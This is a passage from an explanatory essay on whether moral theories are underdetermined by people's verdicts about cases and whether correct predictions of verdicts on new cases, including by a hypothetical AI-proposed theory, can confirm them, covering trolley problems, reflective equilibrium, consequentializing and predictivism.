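# Underdetermination of moral theories by intuitions, and whether predicting verdicts on new cases can confirm them

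## What are moral theories tested against?

A moral theory is a set of principles about which acts are right or wrong, and why. Philosophers usually judge such a theory by its verdicts, which are judgements that a particular act in a particular case is required, permitted or wrong. If the verdicts match what thoughtful people believe about the same cases, that counts in the theory's favour. If they clash, the theory or the beliefs need revising. This looks much like testing a scientific theory against observations, but philosophers have long disagreed about how closely the two compare. Part of the disagreement is about prediction. A scientific theory often gains support when it correctly predicts a result that wasn't used to develop it. It is much less clear whether a moral theory, proposed by a philosopher or an AI system, can gain support by correctly predicting people's verdicts on new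 cases.

### The main theories

Most moral theories belong to a handful of traditions. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most good, counting everyone's equally. Its classical defenders took this good to be pleasure. Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, rules out acts that fail to respect other people as rational beings. In the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) gives similar one-line versions of all three and calls them toy examples, since each tradition contains many rival theories.

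The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that Kant and the utilitarians both oversimplified moral life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists the five basic duties he recognised: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return benefits, to promote the general good and not to harm others. None is absolute, so a person has to weigh them when they conflict. Ross held that the duty not to harm is weightier than the duty to do good, but he did not think anyone could deduce the answer. This makes his theory harder to test than utilitarianism, because two people can accept all five duties and still reach different verdicts.

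Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* describes a textbook picture on which these traditions disagree about both which acts are right and what makes them right. Correspondingly, the opening part of the book, *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, says that a moral theory should both yield the correct verdicts and explain them. Testing a theory against cases bears directly only on whether it yields the correct verdicts.

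### Two trolley cases

The best-known test cases come from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot raised and Judith Jarvis Thomson named. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In Footbridge, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path.

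In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) thought the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everyone she had asked about the footbridge said pushing was impermissible. Most people share her reactions to both cases, according to the New Statesman (2025). These reactions are intuitions. Someone has an intuition when a case or principle seems right or wrong to them and they have not inferred this from a theory.

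To test a theory, an ethicist works out its verdict on a case and compares that verdict with the intuition. Utilitarianism is easy to test this way. On this theory, five deaths are worse than one, other things being equal, so the bystander ought to throw the switch and also ought to push the man. Only the first verdict fits the common intuition.

An opposing principle holds that killing one person is worse than letting five die. Thomson found it in Foot's explanation of why a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to get organs for five dying ones, and she tested it on Switch. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while a bystander who does nothing merely lets five die. So if the principle is true, the bystander may not throw the switch. Thomson took that verdict to be false and rejected the principle.

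Each principle, then, gets one of the two cases right, and a theory that fits both has to find some difference between them. An obvious candidate is Kant's idea that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Thomson made the idea precise enough to test by proposing that a rescuer uses the one to save the five only if the rescuer could not have saved them had the one vanished just beforehand. That is true of the heavy man on the bridge and false of the workman on the side track, so the idea seems to separate the cases. But Thomson then imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would reach them from the other direction if the body of the one workman, who is heavy, did not stop it. The bystander now needs the workman to save the five. Yet Thomson could not believe that the extra track made a major moral difference, and she concluded that the appeal to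 using people could not explain why the original two cases differ.

Thomson herself proposed that a bystander may make an existing threat fall on fewer people, so long as the means do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. This fits both Switch and Footbridge, because turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, while toppling a man off a bridge infringes his even if he lands unhurt. But Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption.

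An ethicist can also keep the theory and give up the intuition. A utilitarian may hold that the common reluctance to push the man is a mistake. Thomson herself eventually gave up her intuition about Switch. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver 2011) recounts her 2008 argument, which starts from a version in which the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to do that. But Thomson reasoned that if he would not sacrifice himself, he cannot decently sacrifice the workman, and if he would, the workman still has not consented. She concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch, even when he cannot turn the trolley onto himself. With that conclusion, the principle she had rejected in 1985 fits both cases.

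Shaver was not persuaded by Thomson's argument. Someone who would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives perhaps has no standing to blacken a stranger's toenail for the same purpose, but ought to do it anyway, since otherwise five people die. Shaver also thought that we are more certain that the bystander may turn the trolley than we are of the principle that might best repair Thomson's argument. Much of moral philosophy depends on comparisons of this kind. When a theory and an intuition conflict, this suggests that at least one of them is wrong, and the ethicist has to decide which by asking what else each choice would require giving up.

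### From intuition to reflective verdict

Some intuitions deserve more trust than others. A person hearing about Footbridge for the first time may recoil before taking in the facts, and people who are frightened or stand to gain from a particular answer tend to judge poorly. It is therefore useful to distinguish an immediate intuition from a reflective verdict, which a person reaches after informed, careful and unhurried thought about a case. The reflective verdict may agree with the first intuition or overturn it.

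In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the political philosopher John Rawls made an early attempt to say which verdicts moral theories should be tested against. The verdicts must come from competent judges, who need only ordinary intelligence but must know the relevant facts, look for reasons on both sides, watch for their own prejudices and be able to imagine other people's interests as their own. A verdict counts only if the judge has nothing to fear or gain from it, has looked into the facts, has given everyone concerned a hearing and feels certain of the result. Other competent judges, at other times, must also have decided similar cases the same way.

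Two of Rawls's conditions matter especially for testing theories. He excluded any verdict that a judge had reached by consciously applying a moral principle, reasoning that nobody can honestly test a principle against verdicts it was used to reach. He also excluded all hypothetical cases, and preferred conflicts likely to come up in ordinary life. This second condition is severe, because it would rule out Switch, Footbridge and the other cases that ethicists have designed to distinguish between theories.

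If verdicts and principles can correct each other, a moral thinker needs a method for revising both. The standard one is reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and verdicts to each other until they cohere. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had described the same process in logic in the 1950s. We amend a rule when it licenses an inference we cannot accept, and we reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Rawls named the method and established it in ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and adds that philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it.

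Reflective equilibrium has a narrow form and a wide one. In the narrow form, a person looks for principles that match their starting verdicts and smooths out a few irregularities. In the wide form, they consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and their other beliefs about people and the world, and they may give up any starting verdict. Thomson's 1985 paper reads much like the narrow form, because in it she looks for a principle to fit verdicts she already trusted. In 2008 she gave up one of those verdicts because of an argument about what people may impose on one another, which is closer to the wide form. The wide form allows trolley problems, despite Rawls's view in 1951. But it also has no end point, and Rawls doubted that anyone could survey all the principles and arguments it calls for.

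Rawls and Ross differed on how readily we should give up a moral verdict. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". Ross was stricter: he allowed that some moral convictions are illusions, but thought we should reject them only on the strength of other convictions that stand up better to reflection, not for the sake of a simpler theory.

### Verdicts as observations

Ross also stated the comparison with science plainly. He called the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people "the data of ethics", and gave them the same role that scientists give to what they see, hear and touch. Baumann defends a more cautious version. He claims only a structural likeness, in which verdicts are related to moral theories as observations are to scientific theories, whatever moral facts turn out to be. He focuses on a problem this raises, which is that rival moral theories may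 fit all the verdicts equally well.

Rawls had already extended the comparison to prediction in 1951. One of his tests of a principle was whether it could yield results that nearly all competent judges would accept, after criticism and discussion, both in existing disputes and in new and difficult cases. He thought this "somewhat analogous" to asking whether an empirical theory can predict unknown facts. He did not say how much such a success should count in a principle's favor.

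Some philosophers would resist comparing intuitions to observations. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a "natural model" of moral theory, on which intuitions are clues to truths we have yet to discover, from a "constructive model", on which they are features of the theory we are building. Intuitions resemble observations of something outside the theory only on the natural model.

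Even for those who accept the natural model, the analogy has a weak point because nobody has an instrument that detects moral facts. A physicist who doubts a colleague's eyes can use a camera or a different detector, whereas an ethicist who doubts an intuition can consult only more intuitions, more people and more principles. Mathematicians cannot perceive numbers either, but they can check their work with proof checkers, which ethicists do not have.

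Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, argued that moral observations differ from scientific ones in what we need to explain them. He accepted that people test moral principles on cases. For example, the principle that one should always prefer five alive and one dead to the reverse passes when a doctor in an emergency room must leave one badly injured patient to save five others, but fails when a surgeon could save five by killing a healthy patient for organs. He also accepted that what we observe depends on the theories we hold, in physics as much as in ethics. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton," the sighting supports the physicist's theory because a real proton is part of the best explanation of it. But when someone sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks at once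 that it is wrong, we need the children, the cat and the onlooker's moral sensibility to explain that thought, and do not seem to need the further fact that the act really is wrong. If Harman was right, the verdict is evidence about the onlooker, but not obviously about anything else.

### An AI that anticipates verdicts

Suppose researchers collect people's reflective verdicts on three hundred cases, including Switch and Footbridge, and give them to an AI system, which proposes a one-page moral theory. The researchers write a hundred cases the system has never seen, work out from the page alone which verdict follows in each, and keep the answers secret. A new group of people who don't know the theory then take their time considering the new cases.

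One of the new cases might be another of Thomson's, in which a hospital ceiling is about to fall on five patients. We can hold it up only by running a pump that will release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. A theory that fitted Switch and Footbridge with a simple ban on pushing people would allow us to use the pump. Thomson thought we plainly may not. Suppose the fresh group agrees with her, the AI's theory implies the same verdict, and the theory also matches the group's verdicts on more than ninety of the other cases.

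That success is good evidence that the theory will go on matching the verdicts of similar people on similar cases. It is much harder to say whether it is any evidence that the theory is true, or that it gives the right reasons for its verdicts. A theory with quite different reasons might have matched the same verdicts. The two groups may also share a mistake. If so, a theory fitted to the first group's verdicts could reproduce the mistake and still pass the test set by the second, and checking it against more of their verdicts would be circular. Yet the page of principles could have failed on any of the hundred cases, and a scientific theory that passed such a risky test would ordinarily gain some support from it.

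## How far do verdicts about cases settle which moral theory is right?

A rival set of principles might fit the same verdicts as the AI's page of principles. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which occurs when the evidence doesn't rule out all but one of several incompatible theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a grocery bill. If you spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each, you can't have bought six oranges, but you can't tell from the total alone whether you bought, say, one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

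In *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter of his 2025 book, Baumann adds that the theories must really conflict. If one person reports that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and another that it boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, they do not hold rival theories. This condition is hard to apply in ethics, where much of the dispute is about whether two theories with the same verdicts are rivals or the same theory stated in two ways.

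### Testing in bundles

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of the problem in 1906. He observed that no hypothesis in physics yields a prediction by itself. To derive one, a physicist also needs other theories, including theories of how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other theories is false, but the experiment does not show which.

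Duhem's best-known example is an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault on whether light consists of particles or waves. Light should travel faster in water than in air if the particle theory is right, and more slowly if the wave theory is right, which is what Foucault found. Duhem argued that this refuted Newton's system of optics as a whole, not the single hypothesis that light consists of particles. Physicists who cared enough could have kept that hypothesis and changed some other assumption about what happens to the particles in water. He also didn't think an experiment could prove a theory by eliminating its rivals, because a physicist is "never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions".

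Blaming the rest of the bundle is sometimes the right response. When Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the mechanics and inferred that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein's general relativity explained it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Duhem's advice to rely on the good sense of scientists would not have helped much here.

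Moral principles, too, are tested together with other assumptions. Thomson used her looped side track to test Kant's idea about using people, but to apply the idea she had to add her own account of when a rescuer uses someone. A Kantian who agrees with her about the loop can keep the idea and reject the account. A utilitarian can respond similarly to the case of the surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy one. Perhaps the utilitarian principle is sound but the assumption that the killing would do the most good is false, because word would get out and people would stop going to hospital.

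Ethicists have an advantage over physicists in testing theories, because they can stipulate the facts of a case. For example, they can stipulate that nobody will ever find out about an act, so a defender of a theory can't explain away a counterexample by disputing that fact. But they can't stipulate what counts as using someone or as a harm, so the defender can always reinterpret those concepts instead.

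In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to everything we believe. He compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and then sees none may give up the belief, conclude that they are on the wrong street, or, in an extreme case, conclude that they are hallucinating. Quine thought we could keep any belief by changing enough of the others, and that even the laws of logic could be revised.

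Baumann finds something close to this in ethics, in the debate over "dirty hands". The political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a president who must decide whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers hold that the president should do it but will act wrongly by doing so. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, hold that if torture has the best outcome, it is simply right. Both sides agree about what the president should do but disagree about whether an act that one should do can ever be wrong. The claim in dispute looks more like a law of moral logic than a verdict about torture. Baumann does not count this as a full case of underdetermination, since the two sides may well disagree about other acts.

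None of this proves that there will always be a rival. Even if we can only test theories in bundles, perhaps only one bundle survives. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argued that the general underdetermination thesis is "little more than speculation" and rests on an impoverished account of how evidence supports theories. So we need to ask more exactly what kind of underdetermination might affect moral theories.

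### Two distinctions

Underdetermination may be transient or permanent. It is transient if current evidence fits several theories but later evidence would decide between them. For example, astronomers could once fit the observed motions of the planets about equally well with the earth or the sun at the centre, but later evidence favoured the sun. Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence would decide between the theories. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has described an intermediate possibility, recurrent underdetermination, in which new evidence settles each contest but new rivals keep appearing.

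The other distinction is between two ways that theories can fit the evidence equally well. Underdetermination is deductive if the theories imply the same evidence, and ampliative if the evidence also supports them equally once we use every legitimate way of judging support. Some creationists hold that God made the earth in 4004 BCE and planted fossils that look much older to deceive us. Their theory can imply everything that geologists observe, so the choice between it and geology is deductively underdetermined, though hardly anyone thinks that the fossils support both equally.

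We can apply these distinctions to ethics by replacing observations with verdicts. Two moral theories are deductively underdetermined if they imply the same verdicts, and ampliatively underdetermined if there is also no other reason to prefer one to the other. The underdetermination is transient if verdicts on further cases would distinguish the theories, and permanent if no verdicts could.

### Counting what fifty verdicts leave open

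Transient underdetermination can be very large. Suppose that only ten yes-or-no features of an act bear on whether it is wrong, such as whether it kills someone or breaks a promise. There are then 2^10, or 1,024, types of case. Suppose also that every verdict is either "permitted" or "wrong", and that people have reached firm verdicts on 50 of the types. Each of the other 974 could go either way, so 2^974 complete assignments of verdicts (about 1.6 × 10^293) fit everything people have decided. Verdicts on a hundred more types, as many as in the imagined test of the AI's theory, would divide that number by about 10^30 and still leave 2^874 assignments.

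The count exaggerates the problem, because most of these assignments follow no pattern and hardly any deserve to be called theories. Suppose we consider only theories on which some of the ten features are forbidden and an act is wrong if it has at least one of those. There are 1,024 such theories, and ten verdicts, one on each type of case that has a single feature, will identify the right one.

But the restriction to patterned theories excludes nearly all the alternatives, and the verdicts do not justify it. Before we look at any case, it rules out the possibility that breaking a promise is wrong by itself but fine when it saves a life. Anyone who prefers patterned theories to patchwork ones needs a further reason, such as simplicity.

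With only ten features, this underdetermination is in principle temporary, since another 974 verdicts would end it. In practice, nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, and an eleventh feature would double the number of types to 2,048. Two people could also agree on all 1,024 verdicts and still disagree about why the wrong acts are wrong, and no number of further verdicts would settle that disagreement.

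### How to copy a ban on killing

Some consequentialists have tried to show that they can match the verdicts of any plausible rival theory by "consequentializing" it. They keep the principle that an act is right if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, but change the ranking until the verdicts match the rival's in every possible world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentializing*).

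Suppose Ben is about to kill five people, and Ann can stop him only by killing an innocent sixth person. A ban on killing an innocent person, even to prevent five other killings, forbids her to do this. An ordinary utilitarian weighs five deaths against one and concludes that Ann ought to kill. To match the ban's verdict, a consequentialist needs a ranking of outcomes on which Ann ought not to kill.

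The philosopher James Dreier described the basic method in 1993, and Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* sets it out in detail. We take whatever the other theory treats as important about an act and count it among the act's consequences. This requires a broad notion of a consequence. Dreier counts the fact that I have told a lie as a consequence of my lying, although my lying does not cause that fact. Similarly, if Ann kills someone, the outcome includes the fact that she has killed. A consequentialist can therefore count killings as bad in themselves, apart from the deaths. But if each killing scores −1, Ann still ought to kill one person, because that scores −1, while refraining scores −5 because Ben then kills five.

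A single ranking cannot reproduce the ban by counting Ann's killings as worse than Ben's. Let *a* be the badness of a killing by Ann and *b* the badness of a killing by Ben. Ann ought to refrain only if *a* > 5*b*. The ban also applies to Ben, so if he could stop Ann from killing five people by killing one, he ought to refrain too, which requires *b* > 5*a*. Together these imply that *a* > 25*a*, which is impossible if killing is bad at all.

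Consequentializers therefore give each agent a separate ranking. Relative to Ann, a killing by her scores −10 and a killing by anyone else scores −1. Relative to Ben, his own killings score −10. Ann compares −10 for killing with −5 for the five killings she could prevent, and refrains. In the reverse case, so does Ben. This sort of value is called agent-relative. An outcome that is better relative to Ann need not be better *for* her, since she may be no happier in it. The idea is that she has a special responsibility for what she does, which gives her a reason to prefer that outcome that other people lack.

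With these scores, Ann ought to kill one person to prevent eleven killings, which matches a ban that allows killing when enough lives are at stake. To match an absolute ban, the consequentialist must rank every outcome in which Ann kills below every outcome in which she does not. If the ban also forbids her to kill one person today to stop herself from killing five tomorrow, the ranking must be relative to times as well as people. After these changes, the two theories are deontically equivalent, meaning they give the same verdict in every possible case. They still give different reasons. A defender of the ban may say that killing the sixth person is wrong because of what it does to that person, while the consequentialist says it is wrong because its outcome ranks lower relative to Ann.

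Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, argued that any plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts. Others, including Campbell Brown, disagree, as Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) notes. The method for constructing these counterparts needs additions to handle some theories, including those that allow for moral dilemmas, where every option is wrong. But even if the method sometimes fails, it creates a problem for testing theories against verdicts if it works for the theory that fits people's verdicts best, because that theory then has a rival that verdicts could never distinguish from it.

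### Same verdicts, different reasons

Some philosophers have concluded from this that we are all consequentialists now. Brown replied that if I hire you to paint my red house blue, and you build an exact replica in blue next door, my house is still red. Likewise, building a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as Kantian ethics doesn't make Kantian ethics consequentialist.

Dreier's own conclusion, that the two theories are notational variants like the two temperature scales, is harder to dismiss. On his view, calling an outcome good means little more than that we should choose it. If so, the ranking on which Ann's killing scores −10 is just another way of saying that she must not kill. This is quite plausible for this ranking, since I chose the number ten only to get the ban's verdict.

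In a 2017 paper, Franz Dietrich and Christian List represented a moral theory by the features of acts that it treats as reasons and by how it weighs them, and they distinguished this structure from the theory's verdicts. Different structures can produce the same verdicts, so we cannot treat theories with the same verdicts as the same theory if we want to know why we ought to act in a certain way. They compared this to Quine's problem of underdetermination in science. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, credits them with the first explicit mention of the analogy, though he had arrived at it independently.

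Dietrich and List say less about why the different reasons should be incompatible, and Baumann tries to explain this. He points out that explanation has a direction. Even if an act respected persons exactly when its outcome ranked highest, saying that it is right because it respects persons would be a different claim from saying that it is right because of the ranking. Schroeder gives the example of Frances Kamm, who holds that we may not kill one person to save others because each person is inviolable, a status that nothing we do can give or take away. A consequentialist can count violations of people as bad outcomes, but that is not what Kamm meant, because inviolability is not an outcome. Baumann regards this as a reason to think the theories are real rivals, not as a refutation of Dreier.

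### Copying in the other direction

Non-consequentialists can likewise recast consequentialist theories in their own terms, which is called deontologizing. Benjamin Sachs suggested taking every verdict that a consequentialist theory yields and writing it down as a commandment, such as "Don't kill Jones". The list gives the same verdicts as the theory, so the two are deontically equivalent for every case on it. Shelly Kagan, discussing a similar procedure, dismissed the result as a shopping list. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, makes the parallel objection in science. A bare statement of a theory's observable implications is what remains of the theory if we decline to believe the rest, rather than a second account of what lies behind the observations.

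The list needs two improvements before it can count as a moral theory. The first is general principles, which deontologizers can borrow from their own tradition. Ross's duties allow a theory to include a general duty to keep promises even though utilitarianism sometimes requires us to break promises, so long as another duty outweighs it in those cases. The doctrine of double effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm that we foresee but do not intend, allows other exceptions.

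A moral theory also has to explain what makes acts right. Portmore showed how a Kantian might explain utilitarian verdicts by insisting that respecting humanity as an end in itself amounts to counting everyone's interests equally and maximizing total utility. This is a strange reading of Kant, but his formula is vague enough about particular acts to make it possible. A more specific principle would leave less room for such readings. If acts were right because they benefited some chosen people, for example, the theory could not match utilitarianism in cases where one of the chosen must suffer for the greater good of others.

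Baumann thinks that deontologizing gives stronger evidence than consequentializing that theories with the same verdicts can be real rivals. A consequentializer uses unusual notions of consequence and goodness, so perhaps the new theory only appears to disagree with the original. The deontologizer pairs a traditional form of utilitarianism with a recognisably Kantian explanation, and if those two are notational variants, then the standard dispute between the traditions had no substance. He admits that it remains to be seen how systematic such theories could become.

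### Parfit's three theories

Derek Parfit reached a similar result without using a recipe. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three moral traditions support the same principles. On his Kantian theory, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. On his rule-consequentialist theory, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. On his version of Scanlon's contractualism, everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Mill and Hare had already suggested that Kantian and consequentialist ethics might agree (Baumann 2025, *Parfit and the Case Study of Case Studies*).

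Parfit thought that everyone has reasons to want whatever outcome is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. It follows that everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best. He also argued that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, so Kantians and rule-consequentialists accept the same principles. If so, they are very likely also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the contractualist's standard. Parfit wrote that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides".

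Parfit's opening claim about reasons is controversial, since a person who would have to give up a great deal for the best outcome may seem to have a decisive reason not to want it. Baumann reports that representatives of all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misrepresented their view and argued in a way that favoured one of the others. If any of these critics is right, the three theories may give different verdicts after all, and ordinary test cases could distinguish them.

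Baumann grants Parfit the convergence. Parfit hoped it would support moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, because deep disagreement between the best theories had seemed to count against that view. But the three theories still differ on what makes an act right. The Kantian says an act is right because everyone could will it, the contractualist because nobody could reject it, and the consequentialist because it would make things go best. Baumann concludes that Parfit has found a case of underdetermination, which sceptics can use against realism.

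A single case of underdetermination can matter more in ethics than in science. If physicists found that the evidence underdetermined one theory of light, they would hardly worry about the whole of science, because that theory covers only part of nature. But a moral theory, as philosophers usually understand it, is meant to cover all acts. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann therefore infers that if Parfit's three theories are the best we have, verdicts underdetermine our whole theory of right and wrong.

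### Are the copies serious rivals?

Many philosophers are suspicious of copying. In 1974, Robert Nozick considered a strategy much like consequentializing and called it gimmicky, a word philosophers still use for it. Scientists similarly object to rival theories that philosophers make up. André Kukla proposed that for any theory, one can construct another on which the first holds whenever someone is observing and different laws hold when nobody is. Working scientists would not take the second theory seriously, even though no experiment could distinguish it from the first.

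Baumann replies that consequentialized theories are not nearly so bizarre. Several respected philosophers, including Amartya Sen and John Broome, had argued for agent-relative value or a broad notion of consequences before anyone used these ideas to reproduce a rival theory's verdicts. Many consequentializers wanted to keep what they found attractive about consequentialism without having to accept that we should cut up patients for their organs. They did not set out to prove underdetermination. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the theories aren't serious, though it doesn't show that they are good theories.

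Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made two more precise complaints about artificial rivals in science. The first is that these rivals are superfluous, because the part that distinguishes them from the original theory has no observable consequences. In ethics, the corresponding complaint is that a copied theory adds no new verdicts. Baumann concedes this but replies that the copy adds a new explanation. He is right that a moral theory is supposed to explain as well as sort acts into right and wrong. But his concession matters to anyone who hopes to confirm theories by prediction, because the copy will pass every test that the original passes while contributing nothing to that success.

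The second complaint is that such rivals are parasitic on the original theory for everything they explain or predict. Paul Hurley pressed this against consequentializing. He argues that we first use the ban to work out that Ann may not kill, and then adjust the ranking of outcomes to agree, which makes the ranking "an explanatory fifth wheel". Baumann answers that this describes how philosophers happened to arrive at the theory, and they might have arrived at it differently. Portmore, for example, proposes to bring our judgements about which acts are right into reflective equilibrium with our judgements about how outcomes rank. A ranking reached in this way would not simply be adjusted to fit the ban.

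I find this answer only half convincing. It shows that the ranking *could* have independent support, but supplies none. Someone would have to find it credible, before thinking about the ban, that a killing by Ann is ten times worse relative to Ann than a killing by Ben. An objection from the philosopher Steven Emet makes this doubtful. He thinks such a ranking makes Ann look fastidious, as if killing the sixth person were wrong because it would stain her own record. He prefers the Kantian explanation that the victim has a dignity which forbids the killing, even though the verdict is the same.

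Consequentializers can claim an advantage of their own, because it is hard to believe that doing what would be best overall could ever be wrong, and many non-consequentialist theories imply that it sometimes is. But Mark Schroeder has questioned whether the copied theories inherit this advantage. The idea that it is never wrong to do what is best is compelling when "best" means best overall, not best relative to a person, and he says he does not understand what it would mean for something to be worse relative to him. Dreier thinks we understand relative value well enough. For example, a chess player who finds a good move does not expect it to please the opponent, and the move may do nothing for the player's own welfare.

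So the case for deductive underdetermination in ethics is strong, and the case for the ampliative kind depends on which theories we compare. There is plenty left to argue about when we compare a ban with its consequentialized copy. There is less with Parfit's three theories, because they share both their verdicts and the principles from which the verdicts follow, and their fundamental claims look about equally simple. Baumann thinks it highly unlikely that any of them has a decisive formal advantage, though he is less sure about other merits. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, sees some use in such ties. When scientists prefer one theory even though the evidence supports its rivals equally well, we can find out what else they value in a theory. We should be able to learn the same about ethicists.

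### What new cases can decide

New cases can separate theories that differ in their verdicts. If the AI's page implies that we may run the hospital pump that kills the sixth patient, and another page implies that we may not, a reflective verdict on the pump supports the page that agrees with it. In the calculation with ten features, each new verdict halves the number of complete assignments that remain. A long series of well-chosen cases could rule out many theories that fitted the first three hundred verdicts.

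A case is much less effective against a whole tradition than against a particular theory. Ethicists often cite the surgeon as a refutation of consequentialism. They cite the murderer at the door, who asks where his victim is hiding, as a refutation of Kantian ethics, because Kantians supposedly may not lie to him. Baumann argues that these cases cannot serve as crucial experiments, because some consequentialist theories forbid the surgeon to kill and some Kantian theories permit us to lie to the murderer. The surgeon case counts against a particular theory, such as the utilitarianism on which only the total of pleasure and pain matters, and even then a defender may reject the verdict. Baumann grants that most ethicists know one counterexample rarely refutes a tradition, and he argues that underdetermination explains why it could not.

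New cases can also reveal that a theory is only a list of verdicts. Suppose a deontologizer has copied a utilitarian's verdict on every case considered so far, and we must now decide how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence (Baumann's example). The utilitarian can work out an answer from the interests involved, but the list has no entry for this case and so gives no verdict. If the deontologizer has replaced the list with duties and rules for weighing them, these may yield a verdict, but it may differ from the utilitarian's because nobody designed the weights for such a case. A consequentialized theory avoids this problem because its ranking includes everything the original theory treats as relevant, so it implies the same verdicts as the original on new cases.

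The deontologizer can wait for the utilitarian's answer and add it to the list. The two theories will then agree again until the next unforeseen case, so the underdetermination is recurrent. A researcher can't tell from the finished lists alone which verdicts were derived from a theory and which were added to it afterward. To find out, the researcher has to ask for both verdicts before either side knows the other's.

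If two theories are deontically equivalent, however, no new case can support one over the other, whatever order the verdicts arrive in. According to probability theory, when we learn a verdict, we should multiply the odds between two theories by the ratio of how likely each made that verdict. If both imply it, the ratio is one, so the odds don't change. If a rival group of researchers consequentialized the AI's one-page theory and entered the copy in the same test, the copy would get exactly the same score. Baumann argues similarly that because every verdict of Parfit's three theories follows from principles they all share, none can make a novel prediction about which acts are right that the other two don't also make.

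## Why might a correct prediction count for more than a fit made afterwards?

The rule for updating the odds between two theories does not seem to depend on whether the verdict or the theory came first. Yet many scientists and philosophers think the order matters. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine three scientists. The first uses her theory to predict a result, runs the experiment and is right. The second runs the experiment and then alters her theory to fit the result. The third secretly runs the experiment, fits her theory to the result and then publicly predicts it, and a repeat of the experiment gives the same result. She has plainly deceived people, but if a fit made afterwards supports a theory as well as a successful prediction does, she has not deceived them about anything that bears on whether her theory is true.

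Philosophers call building or adjusting a theory to fit known data accommodation. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more if the theorist predicted it than if she accommodated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute back at least to the 1840s. The English philosopher of science William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them any weight.

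### Mendeleev's elements and Mercury's orbit

The philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a result as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. This is called temporal novelty, and the usual example is the periodic table. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev noticed that when he arranged the elements by atomic weight, their properties recurred at intervals, but with gaps. In 1871 he claimed that undiscovered elements belonged in the gaps, and he described three of them in detail. Other chemists were sceptical until gallium was found in 1875 and scandium in 1879, both much as he had described. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before the third element, germanium, was found.

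Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argued that only predictivism can explain why chemists came to accept Mendeleev's periodic table after two elements he had predicted were discovered. The 1871 table had 62 elements, and 64 are hardly more evidence for a pattern than 62, so Maher concluded that the predictions themselves must have impressed chemists. Other historians and philosophers think the table won chemists over mainly by making sense of the elements they already knew, and Douglas and Magnus consider the question unsettled.

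Whether a result is temporally novel can depend on facts that seem irrelevant to how well it supports a theory. Suppose a chemist in Brazil had found gallium in 1870 and told only her family. Somebody would then have known the result before Mendeleev predicted it, but it is hard to believe that his theory would have had less support. In the 1970s Elie Zahar and John Worrall proposed instead that what matters is whether the theorist used the result to build the theory. A result is use-novel if the theorist did not use it in this way, even if everyone already knew it.

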